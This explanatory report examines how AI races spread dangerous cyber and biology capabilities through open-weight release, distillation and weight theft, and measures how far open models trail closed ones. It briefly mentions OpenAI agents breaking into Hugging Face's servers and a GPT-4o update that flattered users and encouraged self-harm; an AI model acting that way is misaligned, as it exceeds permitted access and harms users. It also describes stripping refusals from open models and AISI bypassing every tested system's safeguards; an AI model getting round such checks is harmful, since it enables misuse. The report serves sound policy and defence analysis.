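# How AI races spread dangerous capabilities through release, imitation and theft

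## What spreads, by which routes, and where competition comes in

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies compete to offer the most capable general-purpose models, and some of the skills these models gain could help someone break into computer networks or make a weapon. Such a skill, called a misuse-relevant capability, usually appears first in a model that one company runs on its own machines, where staff can refuse requests and ban customers. Later, a comparable model reaches people whom no developer supervises. In between, software vendors, public health agencies and others who would have to deal with the misuse have time to prepare. Competition between developers may shorten this interval, and anyone planning a defence needs to know by how much.

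### Weights, training and running

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them. Each weight sets how strongly one unit in a network acts on another, and the network turns input text into output text. Training sets the weights automatically. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. The first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then adapts the model to particular tasks and makes it decline harmful requests. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year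 since 2020.

Running a finished model takes much less computing than training it. The weights no longer change, and the computer only has to work through the network once for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that it produces. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, charged $40 for a million tokens of output from its new flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). At that price, an answer of about a thousand tokens, or a page and a half of text, costs four cents. The price is not the same as Anthropic's cost of running the model, and a model that first writes out a long reasoning trace (intermediate text on the way to an answer) needs more computing per question than one that replies at once. A company with hundreds of millions of users also spends heavily on running its models, but a small group with one purpose does not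 have to.

Most of the cost of making a model goes into producing a file that is cheap to copy. Anyone who obtains the file can run the model without paying to train it. They need only enough hardware, which they can rent from a cloud provider.

### What a developer can still do after release

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Many people call these models "open source", but most of their developers withhold the training data and code. There are also arrangements in between, such as when a company lets customers adapt a model without giving them its weights. Whether people can download the weights matters most, because it determines what the developer can do afterwards.

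The developer of a closed model keeps a good deal of control over how it is used. Requests pass through the developer's machines, so staff can monitor them and filters can block dangerous questions or answers. Safeguards are all the measures against misuse: trained refusals, filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

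A developer can also give different customers different versions of a model. TecAdmin reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, and that Anthropic offers it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. OpenAI similarly limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. During testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

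The developer of a closed model can also reverse mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Attackers still get round closed models' safeguards at a high rate, as Bengio and colleagues report, but the developer has a chance to notice and respond.

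Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how downloaded copies are used, limit their rate of requests, revoke access to them, update their safeguards, investigate abuse or discontinue them, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Anyone with a copy can switch off any filter that came with it and train away the refusals. Casper and colleagues write that people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. As a counterpart to the GPT-4o episode, they give gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that users were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone install it.

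Companies other than the developer keep a little control over an open model. Hosting sites can delete it, which puts off casual users but doesn't affect the copies people already hold. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats these sites, and the firms that build services on open models, as the main places where anyone can still check identities and watch for abuse. According to guidance from Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". A bank can add its own filters to a model it downloads, but someone who wants the model for an attack will leave them out.

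The same freedom also lets people run models privately on their own machines, adapt them to neglected languages and do independent research. It can help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because advanced closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a July 2026 letter that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. CBS News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. A release can therefore improve defenders' tools while reducing the time they have to prepare.

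### Release, imitation and theft

The simplest way for a capability to spread is release. A developer publishes the weights of a model about as good as the leader's, and everyone gets access to the whole model at once. In one week of November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro this way and the French company Mistral released Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Kimi's weights came out 64 days after the first publicly available closed model with a matching score on a general index, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Such a release spreads the leader's level of capability, though not the leader's own model. It also spreads some know-how, since other developers can study the published model and build on it. Nobody can undo a release, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling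 Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes what a developer does beforehand.

A developer can imitate a model without access to its weights. A fast follower, meaning a developer that reaches a level of capability soon after the leader, partly by learning from the leader's work, can put questions to the leading model and train its own model on the answers. This process, called distillation, passes on part of the leading model's skills, at first to one rival. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art ones. They add that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, since it needs an existing model to learn from.

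How much of the followers' progress comes from distillation is disputed. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asserts that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. That assertion alone does not settle the question, because the committee is arguing for countermeasures, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese companies reject the accusation. A leader that detects the copying can close the accounts used for it, but the rival's model keeps what it has already learned.

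Weight theft transfers the leader's actual model, as does a leak by someone with legitimate access. The recipient may be a single state or criminal group, which can remove the safeguards and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, has no reputation or customers to lose. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that US congressman Ro Khanna warned AI companies in autumn 2026 that a theft by China could erase the American lead with a click. As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case of weight theft.

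In November 2026 Fireworks AI, an American company that supplies AI infrastructure to other businesses, disclosed that intruders had accessed incomplete weights belonging to some of its customers, according to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" in the same incident but doesn't specify weights. Even if the first account is right, incomplete weights fall well short of a working frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time.

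A thief can also gain by stealing less than the weights. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that less ambitious operations could erase a substantial part of a developer's lead. Training methods are an obvious target, since a rival or a state can apply them to its own next model. Courts may punish the thief, but they can't make stolen methods secret again or recall copied weights.

Capabilities that spread by one route can then spread by another. A company that has imitated a leader can publish its model's weights, and a thief can post stolen weights online. A state that steals a model can use it the same day, but attackers without a laboratory or intelligence service behind them mostly can't get capabilities spread by imitation or theft until somebody makes the weights public.

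### Race pressure, and the case that it works the other way

Race pressure is the incentive to release models sooner, more openly or with less protection because a rival may get ahead. Many writers use a broader notion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, defines competitive dynamics as a race to develop and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, which raises the risk that developers release unsafe and error-prone systems. Errors are a different problem from spread, since a model that finds software flaws without mistakes is more worrying in the wrong hands than a faulty one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists racing and proliferation as separate factors. This report examines the claim that racing causes proliferation.

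Competition may spread dangerous capabilities in several ways. It may make developers release earlier. When one announces a breakthrough, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), others come under pressure to respond with their own releases and often cut planned safety evaluations short. Competition may also make developers release more openly, since a company that cannot beat the leader on quality can still win users by giving its weights away. Governments may encourage this for their own reasons; the House Homeland Security Committee calls open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence. Followers also have a reason to copy leading models, because falling behind is costly and distillation is a cheap way to keep up. Finally, competition may discourage developers from securing their weights. Bengio and colleagues write that some of the measures that would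 protect weights against the most capable thieves, such as securing hardware supply chains and facilities, would likely take years. A company that waits for them may lose its market to one that does not.

There is some evidence that competition encourages risky releases, but it is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put participants into a two-player race in which unsafe actions gave a higher immediate payoff and faster progress, but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind led players to act less safely. Players bore the risks they took, whereas the harm from a widely available model falls largely on outsiders, so one would expect companies to show less restraint. But a game is weak evidence about how a company decides to publish weights. Real release dates are also suggestive, since Anthropic, Google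 and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin. However, they may have planned those dates long before. All the models were closed, so if rivalry played a part, it affected when they were released but not whether their weights were published.

Rivalry might equally make firms guard their models more closely. A developer profits from a lead only until competitors catch up, so if it fears imitation it has a commercial reason to hide its model's reasoning traces, watch for suspicious accounts and secure its weights. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and Tom's Hardware suggests that such measures may leave Chinese developers further behind. It also cites tighter American rules on access to advanced chips as a cause, so a wider gap alone would not show that the defences had worked.

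Both accounts could be true of different companies. The same rivalry may push a leader with something to protect to keep its models closed and a follower with little to lose to release its weights. Some spread would continue without the rivalry, because some developers would still publish weights to support research or widen access, and thieves would still want good models. Competition is responsible only for the difference between the time defenders have now and the time they would have if developers competed less.

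To estimate that difference, this report first defines which capability to time, in whose hands, and between which dates. It then reviews measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, followed by evidence on each route. For release, it covers the opening of image generators in 2022 as an early case, developers' reasons for publishing weights today, and the safeguards that still work after publication. For imitation, it covers how distillation works and accusations of its large-scale use. For theft, it covers past cases and the state of developers' security. The report uses this evidence to estimate the preparation time, which runs from when defenders learn of a capability in a closed model to when people who would misuse it have it without safeguards, and how much of that time competition removes. It then compares the preparation time with the time defenders need and examines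 whether export controls on closed weights could slow the spread.

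## Deciding what to time: the capability, the users and the two dates

Estimates of how long defenders have before a dangerous capability spreads depend on which capability is timed and at what level, which users must have it, and the start and end dates. Each choice can change the estimate by months, and some combinations reduce it to zero.

### The capability and the level that counts

"Hacking" is too broad to time, because the preparation time for one hacking skill is already over. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its studies.

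Breaking into a company's network and moving through it without human help is a different skill. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that the earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Whether its release spread a dangerous capability depends on whether that lower level of skill is already dangerous.

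### From a test score to the ability to do harm

In biology, an open-weight model can match a closed model's test score long before it poses the same danger. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, and other leading open-weight models did about as well. Anyone using that score to time the spread would have recorded it as complete at that point.

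That same summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much such models help people in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

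The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The models seemed to help along the way, since a larger share of people with models completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the results afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a small harm, no effect and more than a doubling.

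The models' high test scores translated into little help for novices because experts write the test questions and use the right terms, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Still, the trial is weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

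The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found larger effects. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. That result doesn't show whether they could carry out the instructions. AISI also reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more succeeded more often, but it gives no success rates. Perhaps more determined people both used the model more and succeeded more often. In Hong and colleagues' trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells.

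Participants in this trial mostly used models from the first half of 2025. Later models may not make the mistakes that held the participants back, so the trial doesn't establish the effect of 2026 models. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial also didn't include trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer. But it supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain.

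### The users

The same model helps some users more than others. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* describes a possible attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. It recommends that developers specify these before they test a model, because a test designed around a novice won't reveal much about what a state could do. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, although a novice might have gained very little from the model at the time.

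AISI grades cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. It places opportunistic criminals at the level of one to three years' professional experience, and ransomware developers at three to ten. A model that handles the easier tasks may let a complete beginner carry out attacks for the first time. The same model mostly saves a ransomware developer some work, which also matters if the developer can then attack many more companies.

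A model can also do more when its user spends more on running it. Lyptus Research measured the length of the cyber tasks that a model completes in half its attempts, counted in the hours a human expert would need. For OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, this rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million, The Decoder reports. In AISI's tests, a hundred million tokens on Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. A criminal group could easily afford the extra tokens, so a tester who stops at two million will underestimate what the group can do.

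### When the clock starts

A capability exists from the day a developer's staff have a model that can perform the task, which may be months before outsiders hear of it. Most measurements start at public release, because outsiders can seldom test a model earlier. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured an average lag of four months between closed and open models since January 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. They note that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models, so the true lag is probably longer.

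Defenders cannot start preparing for a capability while only its developer knows about it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes preparation time as a window for defenders with access to the most capable closed systems. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over cybersecurity concerns, the organisations it gave access to could start preparing before any general release. Other defenders could start only once they heard about the model, and had to prepare without using it.

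AISI's earlier report uses a broader term, "adaptation buffer", for the time between defenders knowing of or anticipating a capability and attackers being able to use it. Counting anticipation makes this period start earlier, since anyone who follows the trend can expect better hacking models. But a general expectation gives a software vendor nothing specific to fix, so the date when defenders learn that an actual model has the capability is more useful for planning.

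### When the clock stops

The date when a comparable model becomes available to download is easy to find. A group that can rent servers can use the model soon after that date, but someone who wants to run it at home may have to wait longer.

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one top-end gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run open models as good as the best models, open or closed, from 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared the trends for the best small open models and for frontier models. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and a little over 7 months on each of two sets of difficult questions. On LM Arena, which scores models by users' preferences, it was 12.4 months. Epoch AI cautions that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

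Memory limits the size of the model a card can run. Epoch AI allowed 0.54 bytes for each compressed weight, about 7 gigabytes for the roughly 8,000 tokens of text the model is working on, and about 2 gigabytes for other software. A 32-gigabyte card then has room for roughly 40 billion weights. A long cyberattack may need far more text. At 20,000 tokens, the text takes up about 16 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 25 billion weights.

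Epoch AI's list showed no newer estimate for consumer hardware in late November 2026, but other measurements suggest that small models kept improving quickly:

- Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, compares the best open models that fit on the most expensive MacBook Pro. Their score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes.
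- The investor Tunguz reports that Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion weights, runs on a laptop and scores 52. That is one point above GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion.

Neither source says when a closed model first reached the same score, so neither can be used to update the estimate of 6 to 12 months. A general index also doesn't show whether a laptop model can carry out a long attack.

Costs fall even for people who rent their hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance drops five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, an attack that costs $10,000 in computing today would cost $1,000 to $2,000 in a year.

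One could instead end the period when somebody first observes misuse. This gives the firmest proof that the period has ended, but *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) points out that investigators rarely disclose which model an attacker used, so the first known case may come long after the first actual one. Misuse can also begin on a closed model, before any open-weight model catches up. AISI has bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, though this took ten minutes for one system and more than seven hours of expert work for another released six months later.

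### Why a lag is not preparation time

A lag compares two models: it runs from the date a closed model reaches a score to the date an open-weight model matches it. Preparation time concerns two groups of people, defenders and those who would misuse the capability. The two quantities are related as follows:

Preparation time = lag − delay before defenders learn of the capability + delay before attackers can use the open-weight model.

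Suppose the lag is four months, defenders learn of the capability a month after the closed model's release, and attackers need two weeks to get the open one running. Defenders then have three and a half months to prepare. If they had early access two months before release, they would have six and a half. If a thief took the closed model's weights a month after release, the thief would have the capability as soon as defenders learned of it, so the four-month lag would be irrelevant.

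### One case, several answers

In one example, the users are a criminal group that includes an experienced ransomware developer and can rent servers, and the capability is a model attacking a company network on its own. AISI tests this on a simulated network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The threshold is how far Claude Opus 4.5 gets on average. Anthropic released that model in November 2025, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which gets as far, just under seven months later, in June 2026.

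The group can probably use GLM-5.2 almost immediately. AISI estimates that a full test run costs $46 at Z.ai's advertised price. To host the model itself, the group would need about 400 gigabytes of memory for the weights by Epoch AI's rule, or thirteen top-end gaming cards, plus working memory. A gang could afford to rent that hardware, but a teenager wouldn't have it at home.

Changing only one date gives quite different answers:

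| Date changed | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | November 2025 | June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Start: Anthropic's staff have the model | Before November 2025 | June 2026 | Longer, but outsiders cannot use the extra time |
| Start: a company learns of the capability from AISI's analysis | July 2026 | June 2026 | None |
| End: a comparable model fits on one gaming card | November 2025 | Unknown, but not before June 2026 | At least as long as the original case |
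| End: first known misuse of a similar kind | November 2025 | Late 2025 | Little or none |

Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months shouldn't be used to fill in the gaming-card date, because lags from general benchmarks evidently don't carry over to long attacks. By May 2026, six months after November 2025, no open-weight model of any size had yet matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's network. The last row refers to an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025. The attackers used Claude to automate 80–90% of their operations, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. The campaign only roughly fits the case because it involved a closed model and human direction.

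The threshold for counting a capability as dangerous matters as much as the dates. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 on average, so if only a complete 32-step attack counts, its release did not end the period being timed. AISI's test network also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A company with good monitoring may therefore have had longer than the seven months the test suggests, while one with neglected systems may not have.

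## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates made in 2026 put open-weight models two to ten months behind closed ones. Much of this range comes from researchers' choice of tests and counting rules, so anyone who plans around one of these estimates needs to know which tests and rules produced it.

### How to calculate a lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on the same scale.

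Getting every model onto one scale is harder, because few of them have been run on the same tests. Evaluators usually fit a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability from whatever results exist. On the scale used by CAISI, which is part of NIST, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten (NIST, 2026). If one model solves a task half the time, or odds of 1 to 1, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91% of the time.

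For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.60 on Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, fell just short of that with 150.00. The first closed model to pass Kimi's score was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.45. Kimi K2.6 therefore lagged by 153 days, or about five months.

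The scores are uncertain, though. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is about 148 to 159, which includes the scores of nearly every leading closed model from August 2025 to April 2026. To decide whether an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one, Epoch AI randomly resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates both models' scores each time. It counts the open-weight model as caught up if that model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, even if the closed model scores higher in the other 95%.

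The lag also grows between open-weight releases. If no better open-weight model had appeared after Kimi K2.6, its five-month lag would have grown to more than six months by 28 May. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate averages the lag over every day in the period, including the weeks after closed developers have released a better model and before open-weight developers have matched it. Raschka's figure of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is one model's lag on its release day, so it would normally be shorter than such an average.

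### General ability

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that, since January 2023, open-weight models had taken an average of 3.5 months to reach a level that closed models had already reached, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI rounded the figure to three months in its headline. In points, the average gap was 7, with an interval of 0 to 14.

The update for January to May 2026, which gave the four-month average, puts the gap at 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI adds that the average would be six months instead of four if an open-weight model's own score had to be higher than the closed model's.

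A four-month lag seems short for an 8-point gap, since OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which scores 8 points higher. The 5% rule probably explains part of the mismatch, because it shortens the lag in months but doesn't change the gap in points. The six-month figure is better for judging when an open-weight model became as good as a closed one, rather than possibly as good.

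Other broad tests also give longer lags. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In September Epoch AI reported a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, which uses 60 photographs of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly.

### Hacking skill

In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran each model ten times on its 32-step simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

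| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32-step network | None given; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

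AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is based on GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. However, only eight of the 70 tasks require more than ten years' experience, while a technically minded beginner could solve 18, so the result is least informative about the hardest attacks. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has few test networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

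The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2, and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, someone could make more than forty with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Repeated attempts can make up for some of a model's weakness, but they won't help with a step the model can never do.

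Other measurements broadly agree with AISI's. Lyptus Research, using 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals, put open-weight models 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of task that the best models complete half the time has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open-weight models could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models could, or roughly an hour and a half compared with three hours.

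In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared open-weight and closed models using a version of Epoch AI's index for cyber tests. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The British and American institutes jointly tested one more model, Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far a model progresses from triggering a flaw to running code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome.

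Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which the strongest closed models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

The institutes did not convert these results into months, but a rough estimate is possible because Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten network runs. Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete both of AISI's test networks, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, and AISI dates the jump in capability it saw with Mythos Preview to April 2026. Measured by when each model first completed a full attack, Kimi K3 was at least three months behind.

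Kimi K3 was also much less reliable than the best closed models, which finished in six or seven runs out of ten. If each run had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success. At six in ten, three runs would be enough. Ten runs are too few to estimate Kimi K3's success rate precisely. A real company might also notice the early failures.

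### Is the lag shrinking?

The lag was longer in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that was about as capable, 16 months later, on 23 July 2024. In a 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year.

Comparing that year with the recent four months somewhat exaggerates how much the lag has fallen, because Epoch AI has changed its method. Its October 2025 analysis counts near misses as matches, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, matches GPT-4, with 126, and the lag for GPT-4 is about 14 months instead of 16. The looser rule matters more when lags are short. In 2026, it reduced the measured lag from six months to four.

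The lag has also gone up and down since GPT-4. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was roughly level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. In September, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason at length before they answer, and the gap opened again. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's full o1 scored 20 percentage points higher than the best downloadable model, Phi-4, on a set of difficult science questions and 29 points higher on a set of mathematics problems. In January 2025, four months after o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first strong open-weight reasoning model.

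Because of these swings, the long-run average lag is a poor forecast for any particular capability. How quickly open-weight models catch up seems to depend on how easily other developers can reproduce the leader's latest advance, and distillation may make some advances easier to reproduce than others.

Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from 3.5 months in 2025 to four in 2026, but this is weak evidence that the gap widened. Four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval. The 2025 average also covers only levels that open-weight models had already reached, while the 2026 average adds a day to the lag for every day they fail to catch up. This difference in method alone could account for the half-month increase.

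Evidence from later in 2026 is mixed. A press estimate in November put the lag at up to nine months, and tighter rules on chips and rented computing may have lengthened it. In the same month, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on a general index. On cyber tasks, AISI lowered its estimate from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, but Epoch AI's October estimate of 6–7 months fits both ranges. The lag therefore seems to have fallen from more than a year to well under a year by 2025, with no clear trend since.

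### Errors that make the lag look shorter or longer

Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do so more aggressively than closed ones. That would make open-weight models trail further on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found open-weight models four to six months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

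DeepSeek's R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, but it did not match OpenAI's reasoning models on a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Neither did an improved version released in May 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that no open-weight model had caught up eleven months after o1-preview.

But private tests can overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through third-party hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores. Some closed developers have also had partial access to supposedly private questions. The true lag in general ability could be shorter than eight to ten months, though it is probably longer than public benchmarks suggest. It would also be a mistake to double every published lag, because AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from its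 own cyber tasks and needs no such correction if developers haven't trained on them.

Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, so its estimate of the lag can miss closed models that are still in the laboratory. For example, its table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and without a score. Any resulting error makes the lag look too short, and outsiders can't correct it until the developer reveals when it had the model working.

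A tester who gives one model a better set-up than another can easily create a false lag or hide a real one, because better tools, instructions suited to the job and extra tokens all improve a model's results. In Lyptus Research's tests, a larger token limit raised GPT-5.3 Codex's result from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, or about 1.8 doublings. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress, more than the entire lag that Lyptus Research measured.

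The security company Semgrep tested how well models find a common flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see the record they asked for. GLM-5.2, given only a simple prompt, scored 39% on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, scored 37% with its best model. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that the choice of model mattered less than whether testers paired it with software that directed it to the right code.

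Repeating the test with a larger budget is one way to look for this error. AISI did so with 50 million tokens per task and its full set of 96 tasks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models. However, AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. If so, the true lag is a little shorter than four to seven months.

Researchers know the full length of a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. If they leave out the gaps that are still open, their average covers mostly the advances that were easy to reproduce. OpenAI's o3 had an ECI score of 144.16 in April 2025. Six months later, the best open-weight model with an ECI score was the May version of DeepSeek's R1, at 139.63, and Epoch AI's average lag still left out the levels between those two scores.

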